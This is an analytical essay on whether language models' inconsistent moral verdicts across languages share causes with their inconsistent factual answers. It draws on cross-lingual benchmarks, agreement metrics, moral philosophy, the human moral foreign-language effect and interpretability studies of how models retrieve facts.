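# Whether cross-lingual moral inconsistency is a special case of cross-lingual factual inconsistency

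## What is being compared, and three things "special case" can mean

Cross-lingual inconsistency occurs when a language model gives answers that differ in content when asked the same question in different languages. Researchers have mostly studied it in factual answers, but they have also found it in moral and political ones. Whether moral inconsistency is a special case of factual inconsistency depends on what "special case" means.

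Two invented examples illustrate factual and moral inconsistency across languages. In the first, a user asks a model what year the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon opened, and the model answers 1966 in English and 1974 in Hindi. In the second, the user asks whether it is wrong to move an ailing parent into a care home when you could look after them yourself, and the model answers no in English and yes in Hindi.

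The bridge question is a factual question because the state of the world determines its correct answer, 1966. The care-home question is a value question, meaning that it asks for the model's own moral or political judgment. The word "own" only excludes questions about what some group believes, and doesn't imply that the model has convictions. For example, "Do most Germans think this is wrong?" is a factual question about Germans, even though the belief it asks about is a moral one.

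Some questions are on the border between fact and value. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions the question of whether to leave a tip after a restaurant meal, which would typically get a yes in English and a no in Japanese. Most people who ask this want to know the local custom and have left out the place, even though it sounds like a value question. A model that infers the place from the question's language is localizing its answer.

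A question meant to test values can also end up testing factual recall without anyone noticing. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) asked nine leading models, in four languages, to vote yes or no on 48 Swiss federal referenda. The referenda were held between 2021 and 2026, so the training text probably includes the results, and a model could repeat an outcome from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote on 97.9% of them. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the popular vote on referenda held after the models' release dates, though the samples were small. Memory is probably not the whole explanation, but a high consistency score on such items may partly measure factual recall.

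### How a model arrives at an answer

A model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a network until the network predicts a huge body of text well. The amount of text varies greatly by language. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) reports that Spanish made up 4.47% of one 2026 crawl of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, while Indonesian made up 1.01% and Persian 0.88%. Many facts appear in only one or a few languages. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) calls the language in which a fact appeared the source language, and another language in which someone asks for it a target language.

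After pretraining, developers use preference tuning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that follow a set of written principles. Harmlessness is often one of the criteria, so developers train models directly on some moral topics, but presumably very little on facts such as the opening dates of bridges.

A model processes a question through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every piece of the text, and these lists are the model's internal representations, which researchers can partly read. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) fits a simple classifier, called a probe, to the numbers at a given layer to test whether the information needed to judge a claim is present before the model gives its verdict. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) describes multilingual models as processing facts in an English-centered concept space before producing words in the language in question.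 If that is right, the correct content can be present internally but lost when the model produces its answer, which is an output-stage failure.

The last layer gives a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and it can produce different answers to the same question on different tries. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is; at zero, the program always picks the most likely piece. The most common answer over many tries is the modal answer, and the spread around it is the response variance.

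So there are two ways to get 1974 in Hindi. The modal answer in Hindi may also be 1966, and 1974 was an unlucky draw. Or the modal answer in Hindi may be 1974, which would be a modal shift between the languages that repeated asking will not remove. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) draws ten answers at each of two temperatures and uses the frequency of an answer to estimate its probability. Two studies of value questions avoid random sampling. Barmettler set the temperature to zero, and Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, took the answer option with the highest probability.

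### Scoring agreement

The simplest score is the share of items that a model answers alike in all the languages tested. On the Swiss referenda GPT-5.4 reached 97.9% and Mistral Large 50.0%. With more than two languages one has to decide what "alike" requires. If three languages bring a yes and the fourth a no, a score that demands unanimity counts the item as a failure, while a score that averages over pairs of languages counts three pairs out of six as agreeing. Resck and colleagues report both kinds, along with a third that corrects for agreement by luck:

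$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. On yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally common, $P_e$ is 0.5, so 75% raw agreement gives a κ of 0.5. On open questions about dates, $P_e$ is close to zero, so the same 75% gives a κ of about 0.75. Raw agreement percentages for yes-or-no moral questions and open factual questions are therefore on different scales.

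Agreement also differs from accuracy. Resck and colleagues imagine a model that is right 60% of the time in each of two languages but fails on entirely separate questions, so it agrees with itself on only 20% of the items. Conversely, a model that gives the same wrong date in every language is perfectly consistent. Some researchers who study factual consistency dislike rewarding that, so they build correctness into the score. *Fair Fact-Checking* takes the claims a model judges correctly in English and counts how many it also judges correctly in another language. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) measures how far the correct answers in two languages overlap.

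Neither of these scores can be applied to the care-home question unless someone first decides which verdict is correct. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does something close to this by grading the moral judgments of 13 models against the verdicts of human annotators. The results show how well a model matches people in each language, but a model can match annotators equally well in two languages and still give different verdicts in them.

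### Three readings of the claim

On the behavioral reading, the factual and the moral case are both cases of answers changing with the language. The measurements already mentioned show that this happens, although the size of the effect varies a good deal. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) found the models it tested relatively consistent across English, Chinese, German and Japanese. But the behavioral reading is easy to satisfy. Refusals change with the language too. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of Barmettler's short German prompts and 54% of the Romansh ones. This does not by itself show that refusals and wrong dates have a common origin.

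On the causal reading, whatever makes a model's factual answers change between languages also makes its moral answers change. This could easily be false. Labat and colleagues, who deliberately left factual questions out of their questionnaire, treat the matter as open. They suggest that studying models' internals could settle whether models answer value questions the same way they answer factual ones.

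On the normative reading, both are errors of the same kind. Two different opening years for one bridge cannot both be right, so the disagreement by itself proves an error somewhere. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, make the equivalent point that a perfectly accurate model must also be perfectly consistent. Two conflicting verdicts on care homes prove an error only if one adds a standard. Moore and colleagues' standard is that a person fluent in several languages will answer translations of a question similarly, and they assume that consistency is a necessary condition for having a value at all. By that standard the model is at fault for incoherence, whichever verdict is right. But not everyone wants uniform answers, even in medicine. Among medical professionals in the United States surveyed for *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual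 Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), 57% preferred answers adapted to the language over consistent ones.

The causal reading can be true without the normative one, and vice versa, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Suppose a weak command of Hindi causes both of the invented examples. The two cases then share a cause, but the answer 1974 is false, while the Hindi verdict on care homes may be defensible. Alternatively, both answers could be errors with unrelated causes.

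The choice of definition can also decide the question in advance. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) uses "cross-lingual factual inconsistency" for models' failure to reliably express in other languages knowledge that they encode. That definition includes a cause. Under it, the care-home example qualifies only if the network encodes a single verdict and fails to express it in Hindi, so a model with two equally settled verdicts is excluded. The thinner definition, which requires only that answers to translations of the same question differ in content, leaves the cause open.

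### The causal reading as an argument

Written out, the causal reading rests on three premises.

1. Factual inconsistency has a known cause.
2. That cause acts on any content, moral content included.
3. No further cause is needed for the moral variation that researchers observe.

If all three hold, moral inconsistency is factual inconsistency with a different subject matter.

Premise 1 is less secure than it sounds because researchers have proposed several causes of factual inconsistency. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) points to language silos, where information learned in one language is unavailable in another. Diskind and colleagues point to facts that the network holds but can retrieve only in some languages, and Piratla and colleagues point to response variance in the target language. The premise would fail if none of these accounted for most of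 the inconsistency, or if different facts went wrong for different reasons. In the second case, one could still make the argument separately for each cause. Even if premise 1 were false, the conclusion could be true, since factual and moral inconsistency could share a cause that nobody has identified. If the models that are most inconsistent on facts were also the most inconsistent on values, that would be some evidence for a common cause, although a poor model may be bad at both for separate reasons.

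The clearest way to refute premise 2 would be an experiment that removes the suspected cause and makes the factual answers consistent across languages, but leaves the moral ones as inconsistent as before. A mechanism might also depend on something that facts have and values lack. The silo account, for example, needs a source language, and the view that children owe care to their parents has none, because people write about it in every language. One can repair the account by supposing that each silo contains its own opinions, so that the Hindi and English texts favor different views on care homes. But that is a different mechanism, because in the factual case the Hindi text lacks the information, whereas here both texts have content that conflicts. A defender could still describe the common cause broadly enough to cover both cases ("the training text differs between languages"). Premise 2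 would then hold, but the common cause would explain very little.

The stage at which the difference arises also matters for premise 2. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) objects that most cross-lingual evaluations cannot separate the effect of the question's language from the effect of the language of the model's written reasoning, because they either change both together or change only the question's language. A cause that operates when the network retrieves a fact could be real and general, yet play no part in a moral difference that first appears in the reasoning.

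Premise 3 would fail if moral answers showed extra variation with a pattern of its own. For instance, they might follow the opinions of a language's speakers, or differ between two languages in which the model does equally well on facts. Such variation could come from localization, or from preference tuning that had a stronger effect on some topics than on others. Resck and colleagues illustrate localization with a prompt that identifies the user as British and asks about literature. The model answers Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish.

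The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. On a benchmark with verdicts collected separately from speakers of each language, Farid and colleagues found that models scored 0.75 in English and 0.32 in Hindi, on an accuracy-like measure with a maximum of 1. A proficiency penalty, the general loss of performance in a language the model handles less well, could produce that gap without any specifically moral cause. But Labat and colleagues found that the same models in the same eight languages gave uniform answers to some value questions and answers that varied by language to others. It is not obvious why a general weakness in a language would affect only some questions. This is only moderate evidence against premise 3, because models learn some facts better than others, so the consistency of their factual answers across languages presumably also varies by question.

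Premise 3 can also fail while the first two hold. The claim is then partly true, because moral inconsistency has one component that it shares with factual inconsistency and another that is peculiar to values. Subtraction may not separate the two correctly. Suppose a model's English and Hindi answers differ on 20% of factual questions and 35% of value questions, with the same format and number of options. Subtraction would count 20 percentage points as shared and 15 as peculiar to values.

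The subtraction assumes that the shared cause affects factual and moral answers equally, and there is no particular reason to think it does. On many value questions the top answers are probably nearly tied, so a disturbance too small to change a well-learned date could change the moral verdict, and all 35 points might come from the shared cause. The subtraction could also overestimate the shared cause's contribution, if moral commonplaces occur in every language and are harder to dislodge than an obscure date. Scores that compare the whole ranking of candidate answers, such as the RankC score that Qi and colleagues use, help a little because they can reflect a disturbance before it changes the top answer. Separating the components properly would require removing the factual cause and counting the moral disagreements that remain.

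## When a different answer is a mistake

If a model gives different opening years for a bridge in two languages, at least one answer is wrong. Different verdicts on care homes prove an error in the same way only if the moral question has one right answer, and philosophers disagree about whether moral questions do.

### If there is one right answer, and if there isn't

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them. If realism is correct, and a question describes the case fully enough to have an answer, then "wrong" and "not wrong" cannot both be true. A model that answers yes in Hindi and no in English is therefore mistaken in at least one language, though the disagreement doesn't show which. A realist can still reach different verdicts for different families, because whether it is wrong to move a parent into a care home may depend on how good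 the home is.

So realism supports the normative reading, at least for fully described cases, but it doesn't support the causal reading. Suppose the Hindi verdict is the false one. The model may have learned it accurately from Hindi text whose writers mostly hold a false view. Or the developers may have done their preference tuning mainly in English, which corrected only the English verdict. Or the model may handle Hindi badly and have misread the question. A realist would count the verdict as a moral error in all three cases, but only the misreading would obviously also cause errors about facts such as dates.

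Moral relativism is the view that a moral claim is true or false only relative to some standard, usually that of a society. On this view, "Is it wrong?" is incomplete in the same way as "What is the legal drinking age?", so a yes in Hindi and a no in English can both be correct. But the Hindi answer still has to fit the standard that applies to the person asking. Even for a relativist, it is a mistake if no community of Hindi speakers would accept it, or if it fits Delhi when the user's standard is that of Leicester. Relativism therefore permits answers to vary only with the relevant community's values, and whether models' answers vary this way is an empirical question. Relativism also makes the moral question more like a factual one, because once the standard is fixed, all that remains is to work out what it implies.

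Reasonable pluralism, a term from the political philosopher John Rawls, is the idea that careful, well-informed people will keep disagreeing about some moral questions even if none of them has reasoned badly. It is compatible with moral realism because it concerns what people can reasonably believe, and one of two reasonable people may still be wrong. Two people who give different answers can cite reasonable pluralism in their defense, but it is much less clear that it justifies a single model giving both answers. A person who condemned care homes one day and approved of them the next could not defend the inconsistency by pointing out that both views are reasonable.

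Moore and colleagues concede that consistency is sometimes the wrong goal, for instance when a model has to play the many users of a simulated social network. But even if a model isn't a single reasoner and should reflect the range of human opinion, giving one verdict per language doesn't do that. Reasonable people disagree within Hindi and within English, so a model that reflected them would set out both views in both languages. Pluralism also applies only to some questions, since hardly anyone would find it reasonable for a model to condemn murder in German and approve of it in Japanese.

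### Factual questions with several right answers

As the relativist's comparison with the drinking age suggests, some factual questions have different correct answers in different places. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) presents LocQA, a benchmark of 44 questions whose answers depend on a place the question doesn't name. The questions cover facts such as the national emergency number, the end of the tax year and the name of the first president. Bilingual annotators translated them into 12 languages and supplied answers for 49 locales, each a country paired with a language that at least a million people there speak natively, for a total of 2,156 answers. Users often need different answers to these questions in different languages. A model that gives 911 as the emergency number in every language is consistent but wrong for Spain, where the number is 112.

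The researchers put the bare questions to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and had another model record which countries' answers appeared in each response. They then measured how far the models defaulted to the United States when asked in other languages:

$$B_{US} = P_{\text{obs}}(A_{US}) - P_{\text{exp}}(A_{US})$$

Here $P_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of responses that include the US answer, and $P_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected because other countries sometimes have the same answer. For example, Indonesia has the same drinking age as the US in the dataset, 21, so a response of 21 in Indonesian is not evidence that the model defaults to the US answer. On average, 50% of responses included the US answer, compared with an expected 26%, which gives a bias of 0.24. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

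Much of this bias toward US answers is milder than error. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one without being asked. In another 8.7%, several answers were valid in different places where the language is spoken, and the model chose the one that matched the US. The US answer replaced the local one entirely in only 6.5% of responses. For example, when a French speaker asked when "the constitution" was signed, a model answered September 17, 1787.

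Models also favored large countries within a language. French answers over-represented France and under-represented Haiti and Mali, and across all locales representation rose with the logarithm of the number of speakers (r = 0.64). Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, raised the US bias in every model family compared, but tended to reduce the differences within a language. The researchers' explanation is that tuned models list more answers per question and usually include the American one.

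LocQA's questions don't name a place. Once a question does, two conflicting answers prove an error, just as they do for the bridge. When Mor-Lan and colleagues named the country in the prompt, a US answer that did not fit that country was wrong. (Among models with more than 70% accuracy, the better ones made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were US answers.) But a consistency score computed on translations that don't name the place still counts a correct change of country as a failure and a misplaced 911 as a success. LocQA leaves out moral norms, so its percentages don't show how often models localize a moral verdict.

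Clinical guidelines are a harder case, because the right advice is not purely a matter of fact even when the place is specified. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* compares guidelines for osteoporosis, the loss of bone density. Both the American guideline and the one for German-speaking countries are meant to identify patients at high risk of a fracture. The American one combines bone density with a risk calculator of about ten variables, and the German-language one uses a tool with about fifty variables besides bone density, age and gender. Doctors in Boston and Munich could therefore follow their guidelines correctly and advise the same patient differently. The researchers attribute such differences to the evidence, social and economic conditions, and subjective preferences. Writing a guideline requires estimating how likely a fracture is, which is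 a factual question, and deciding how much risk justifies treatment, which is partly a question of values.

The paper also describes how other researchers used HealthBench, a set of medical grading criteria, to grade a chatbot for women in India. The chatbot lost marks for dietary advice suited to India because the advice did not match a list of fish sold in the US, which is itself a local standard of correctness.

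### Three questions that look alike

The question "Do most people in India think it is wrong to move an ailing parent into a care home?" specifies a country, and an opinion poll could settle it, so the answer should be the same in every language. A user who asks "Is it wrong?" is asking for the model's own judgment. A user who asks "Should I move my mother into a care home?" is asking for advice, and good advice depends on her health and wishes, what the family can afford, and the homes nearby.

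Only the question about Indian opinion is plainly factual. When asked for advice, a model might treat Hindi as a clue to the user's circumstances and recommend something different from what it recommends in English, while applying the same moral principles in both. A model might also answer a different question in each language, reporting local opinion in Hindi and giving its own verdict in English. A test that records only yes or no would wrongly score this as a change of moral judgment.

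This assumes that language is a usable clue to the user's situation. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency* gives the standard objection that people in Madrid, rural Oaxaca and Buenos Aires may all ask in Spanish but differ a good deal in clinical norms, resources and health beliefs. The reply is that language is always available, while often nobody mentions the user's country or health system.

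I think the reply explains why models guess, but doesn't show that guessing is the best policy. Given LocQA's results, a model that guesses the user's country from their use of Spanish will tend to choose Spain, Mexico or the US, which is little use to someone in Honduras. It could instead ask where the user is, or answer "112 in Spain, 911 in Mexico", which is correct and the same in every language.

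Language is an even poorer clue for value questions. If we know a user is in Madrid, we can look up her emergency number, but we still don't know her view of care homes, because people in Madrid disagree about them.

### What professionals prefer

*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* reports a survey of 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States: 170 medical professionals, 121 people working in natural language processing (the field that builds language models) and 57 anthropologists. Respondents read that automated systems sometimes answer the same medical question differently in different languages, and chose between two positions. The consistency option was that language should not influence the answer, which should rest only on current scientific knowledge. The adaptation option was that language is part of cultural identity, so the answer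 should follow the medical practices of the language's culture.

Averaged over the three countries, 61.2% of NLP respondents, 53.7% of medical professionals and 19.2% of anthropologists chose consistency. Among medical professionals, the share was 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the US. Of the medical and NLP groups, only the German medical group had a split that differed significantly from fifty-fifty. At least 75% of anthropologists in each country favored adaptation, but each country's sample included only 17 to 20 anthropologists.

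It's hard to know what the respondents were endorsing, because they had only two options. Neither fits someone who believes that treatment should follow national guidelines but that language is a bad way to guess the country. Neither fits someone who wants the same medical content everywhere, explained in a way that suits the patient, which was the most common theme in the optional comments (13 of the 44 relevant ones). Respondents also had to choose one policy for all medical questions, even though screening schedules vary by country and the way a drug works does not. The researchers chose the two options deliberately, to mirror the two camps in the literature, and they acknowledge that the format cannot separate views about content from views about communication. Some of the sampling was also loose. The expertise check for NLP respondents recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific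 included completing the title of a famous paper.

Even a lopsided result would have shown only what professionals want. The researchers found no study testing whether patients are better off with consistent or adapted answers.

Eleven open-weight models also answered the survey question, and some models' answers depended on the language. Asked 20 times in each language without an assigned profession, Aya Expanse 32B chose adaptation every time in English and German and consistency every time in Spanish. Gemma 4 31B chose consistency all 60 times. Sampling luck doesn't explain a complete reversal over 20 runs, so Aya Expanse shows a modal shift on whether answers should shift. But the test used only one question, with one wording per language, so a quirk of the Spanish translation could be responsible.

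### Whether fluent bilinguals answer alike

One can also argue that a changed moral verdict is a fault without assuming moral realism, by appealing to how people behave. Moore and colleagues' standard is that a person fluent in several languages will answer translations of a question similarly. They did not test this on people, since their 165 human participants answered only in English. Their comparison with humans therefore covers paraphrases and related questions but not translations.

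In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) tested whether people answer a moral dilemma differently in a foreign language. They used the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a train from killing five people is to push a heavy man in front of it. In their first experiment, with 317 people in four countries, 20% said they would push him when they read the dilemma in their native language and 33% when they read it in a foreign one. In the second, with 725 native speakers of Spanish or English, the figures were 18% and 44%. Psychologists call this the moral foreign-language effect.

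People who struggle with a language might answer at random, which would pull a low percentage up toward 50. To check this, the researchers also used the switch dilemma, where one can divert the train onto a track with one man on it. Random answers should have lowered the high percentage of people who would divert the train, but it was 81% in the native language and 80% in the foreign one.

Culture could also have explained the result if, for example, Spanish brought more collectivist norms to mind. The second experiment therefore tested native speakers of each language in either English or Spanish. Native English speakers chose to push the man more often in Spanish (40%) than in English (18%), while native Spanish speakers chose to push him more often in English (47%) than in Spanish (19%). The answers depended on whether the language was foreign. Even a relativist would struggle to defend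 this variation, because the participants' culture was the same in either language. Models could be checked in a similar way. If a model's moral answers change because it is weak in a language, they might move in the same direction in every language it is weak in, whereas localization should move them toward what the speakers of each language believe.

Later work found a smaller effect. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) pooled 46 samples with 9,672 participants and found a standardized difference of g = 0.23. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect was 0.32 for personal dilemmas such as the footbridge, and 0.11, not reliably different from zero, for impersonal ones such as the switch. The usual conversion from odds ratios puts the footbridge result in Costa and colleagues' second experiment at about 0.7 on this scale.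 *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review, cites a meta-analysis in which the effect for personal dilemmas was below the benchmark for a small effect.

Moore and colleagues' assumption is about fluent people, and most of these participants were not fluent. The evidence on fluency conflicts. *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis that included 38 moral experiments, found that proficiency made no difference to the effect, although the similarity of the two languages did. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) found fewer utilitarian choices among people with higher proficiency. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 57 experiments from only 11 articles. It found the effect in nearly 85% of the experiments that gave personal dilemmas to people of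 intermediate proficiency, but no systematic pattern at high proficiency. *Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals* (2018) reports that responses depended on which language was dominant even in people who had learned both early.

The assumption is therefore probably a fair approximation for highly fluent people, but a poor one for people working in a language they half know. It is also an assumption about individuals, and Costa and colleagues gave each participant the dilemmas in only one language. They showed that the language changes how likely people are to push the man, but not that any one person gives contradictory answers. They regard the effect as a distortion, since they hold that the answer should not depend on the language as long as one understands the problem, so the effect does not justify similar inconsistency in models.

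Vives, Aparici and Costa (2018) provide the nearest evidence on whether people's factual answers also change with the language, in *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making*. In six studies, they found no sign that a foreign language alters outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) or the representativeness heuristic (judging probability by resemblance to a stereotype). They suggest that the effect may be limited to decisions in which emotion plays a causal role. But these studies tested reasoning, which is a different task from recalling a date. Working in a foreign language takes more mental effort, so a Portuguese engineer who knows that a bridge opened in 1966 may need longer to say so in English, or may misunderstand the question. It would be odd if she sincerely answered 1974. If that is right, people's moral judgments shift with the language without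 a matching shift in their factual answers, which is some reason not to assume that the two kinds of inconsistency occur together in models. It is a weak reason, because models' factual answers do change with the language.

The cause of the effect also matters to how closely the human case parallels the factual one. Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language dulls the emotional reaction to pushing someone, which has no obvious counterpart in the recall of dates. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found that a foreign language dulled emotions in both the footbridge and the switch dilemma but changed only the footbridge judgments, and that the dulling did not account for that change. They propose that a foreign language reduces access to knowledge of social and moral norms. On their account, people learn the rule against killing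 mostly in their native language, so it comes to mind less readily in another. That would be a retrieval failure, much like the one some researchers propose when a model can state a fact in one language but not in another.

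## Why factual answers change with the language: separate stores or failed retrieval

Suppose a model gives the right opening year for the Lisbon bridge in Portuguese and a wrong one in Hindi. It may have learned the year from Portuguese text and stored it in a form that only a Portuguese question can reach, which would be a language silo. Or the year may be in a store shared by all languages, and the model either fails to retrieve it when asked in Hindi or loses it while putting the answer into Hindi. Premise 1 of the causal reading was that factual inconsistency has a known cause. Silos and failed retrieval are two of the leading candidates for that cause, alongside Piratla and colleagues' view that answers simply vary more in the target language. The silo and retrieval explanations apply quite differently to value questions.

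### Facts that models state in one language only

*Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* tested 14 models in 13 languages, each paired with a country, such as Arabic with Saudi Arabia and Swahili with Kenya. The roughly 800 questions covered cities, artists, festivals and politicians, and the answer was always a country. Several models placed the artist Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English, Hindi or Swahili. Llama-3-70B, the most accurate model, was wrong on 2.4% of questions in the language of the country concerned and on 9.9% in other languages. For the smaller Llama-3-8B, the error rates were 4.6% and 25.8%.

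These gaps may overstate the silo effect. When the question is in the associated language, the right answer is always that language's country. A model with no training data about Al Shashai can therefore answer correctly by guessing Saudi Arabia whenever a question is in Arabic. In Swahili, the same strategy would lead it to guess Kenya and get the answer wrong. The researchers saw this kind of regional bias in a separate task where models matched personal names with countries.

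*ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that is much harder to pass by guessing. Its questions come from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages, on the assumption that a topic missing from the Hindi Wikipedia, for example, is also rare in Hindi training text. A model wrote the questions, and the researchers kept the 384 that human annotators approved and translated each into the other 11 languages. One question asks who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films (Tobias Meister). The transfer score measures how often a model that states a fact correctly in the source language also states it correctly in the other languages.

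Gemini 2.0 Pro did best overall, answering correctly in both the source and the target language 41.6% of the time. It transferred 65.0% of the facts it got right in the source language. GPT-4o transferred slightly more, 67.0%, but got fewer right in the source language. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) transferred between 17% and 40%. The scored set seems to include the source-language originals, which count as transferred by definition. If so, Gemini's 65% would be nearer 62% without them. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may do better, although size alone did not help much. Across seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, transfer leveled off at around 14 billion parameters, and the larger versions improved mainly by getting more facts right in the source language.

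*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) found a similar pattern in 31 languages, using questions that native speakers wrote about locally known topics. Of the questions a model answered correctly in the local language or in English, no model answered more than 46% correctly in both. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B scored highest. The 46% figure is lower than Goldman and colleagues' partly because it counts losses in both directions. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average scores imply that it missed in English roughly 43% of the questions it answered correctly in the local language, and missed in the local language roughly 30% of those it answered correctly in English.

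That 30% is hard to explain if models store facts in silos. Bengali text presumably covers a Bengali radio station best, so a model with silos should seldom find the answer only in English. Some of the loss is probably an artifact of the scoring, which accepted only answers that matched a listed one word for word. Hupkes and Bogoychev also caution that they did not study the models' training data, so it is unknown which of these facts also appeared in English.

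### Hints, scripts and deleted facts

Scores like these can't separate the two accounts. If a model names Tobias Meister as Brad Pitt's German dubbing actor when asked in German but not in Japanese, it might have a separate German store, or it might have a shared store from which it failed to retrieve the fact in Japanese. Goldman and colleagues came closer to separating the accounts by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash hints. Without a hint, it transferred 62.3% of the facts. A general hint to use knowledge from another language made little difference (64.4%), but naming the source language raised transfer to 70.0%. The name of a language may help a model guess what sort of name to produce, but it doesn't identify the actor who dubs Brad Pitt. At least some of the missing facts were therefore probably already accessible from the target language.

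Adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised transfer further, to 75.8%. This is weaker evidence because the title can reveal the answer, as it presumably does when the article is about Tobias Meister. With the article's text in the prompt, transfer was 96.0%. So the model could nearly always read the question and write the answer in the target language if the prompt contained the fact.

Transfer also depended heavily on script. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred every fact from German to Indonesian but only 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. Indonesian is unrelated to German, but both use the Latin alphabet, so most names look the same in the two languages. On average, 78.6% of facts from Hindi sources transferred to other languages, while only 59.6% of facts from sources in other languages transferred to Hindi. If Hindi facts were held in a sealed store, they would not have transferred to other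 languages. Transfer seems to fail mainly when the question is in Hindi, although Indian topics may also get more coverage in English than Wikipedia suggests, which would make Hindi facts appear to transfer better than they do.

All of this uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training text. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) controlled the training text directly. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text from which they had deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject of any of their 500 test facts. The model then had to pick the right one of five plausible endings for a Persian sentence about each fact, such as where Einstein died.

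| Training | Correct in Persian, if correct in English | Correct in Persian, if wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| English, then Persian without the subjects | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| English, then all the Persian text | 59.7% | 32.1% |

The English-only model is the baseline for answering without any Persian, and it scored a little above the 20% expected by chance. The model that had never seen the subjects in Persian scored about 12 percentage points above that baseline on the facts it had in English, and no higher on the others. So some knowledge crossed from English into Persian, but not much. The further 20 points in the last row came from reading about the subjects in Persian, so much of what looks like transfer in ordinary models is probably direct learning. Deleting a similar amount of unrelated Persian text left accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests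 that the loss of text itself does not explain the gap.

Transfer rose with the number of times a subject appeared in the English text. It was close to the English-only level for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions, and between 46% and 51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million.

The low figure may reflect failed access rather than separate stores, because the deletion also removed the Persian spelling of each name. A model that has never seen "Einstein" in Persian script has to work out who is meant before it can retrieve any facts about him. When Oji and colleagues restored the names in neutral sentences that revealed none of the facts, overall Persian accuracy fell from 32.4% to 28.0%, so familiarity with the name alone evidently doesn't help. But neutral sentences also do little to link the Persian name to the English one, so the experiment doesn't rule out either explanation. It also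 used a small model and a difficult pair of languages, with different scripts and almost no shared vocabulary.

### Following a fact through the layers

To find out whether a network has stored a fact but failed to retrieve it, researchers have to look inside the network. *Lost in Multilinguality* and *Paths Not Taken* both use the logit lens, which converts the list of numbers at a middle layer into a ranking of possible output words, as if that layer were the last. Researchers can then track the correct answer's rank from layer to layer, both in English and in the language of the question.

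*Lost in Multilinguality* studied two models, LLaMA2-7B, whose training text was about 90% English, and BLOOM-560M, whose training text was 31% English. The study used 2,619 facts, such as the capital of Canada. When someone asks LLaMA2 for that capital in Chinese, recall goes roughly as follows.

1. *Working out what the question asks for.* From about layer 9, the internal numbers for a question about a capital differ clearly from those for a question about an official language. Questions about the capitals of Canada and Spain still look alike, even when one is in Chinese and the other in English. The researchers infer that the network is processing the relation ("capital of") in a way that hardly depends on the language.
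2. *Retrieving the answer.* From about layer 12, questions about different countries diverge too, and the correct answer climbs the ranking. In LLaMA2 it usually appears in English, so "Ottawa" comes up even though the question is in Chinese.
3. *Converting the answer.* From about layer 28, the English word drops back and the Chinese one takes over.

In the paper's main example, LLaMA2 internally reaches "Ottawa" but then outputs the Chinese word for Toronto, so the failure is at the output stage. On average, for facts that the models got right in English and wrong in another language, the correct answer also rose in the middle layers before a wrong one overtook it during conversion into the other language. BLOOM went through the same steps at different layers, but its middle layers mixed English with French, Spanish and other languages in Latin script, so the shared stage need not be English.

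*Paths Not Taken* places most of the failures earlier. It tested Llama-3.2-3B on 477 facts in six languages, and the model answered 21.3% of the questions correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer appeared around layer 21, but the model didn't translate it into the target language. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer never reached the top of the model's ranking.

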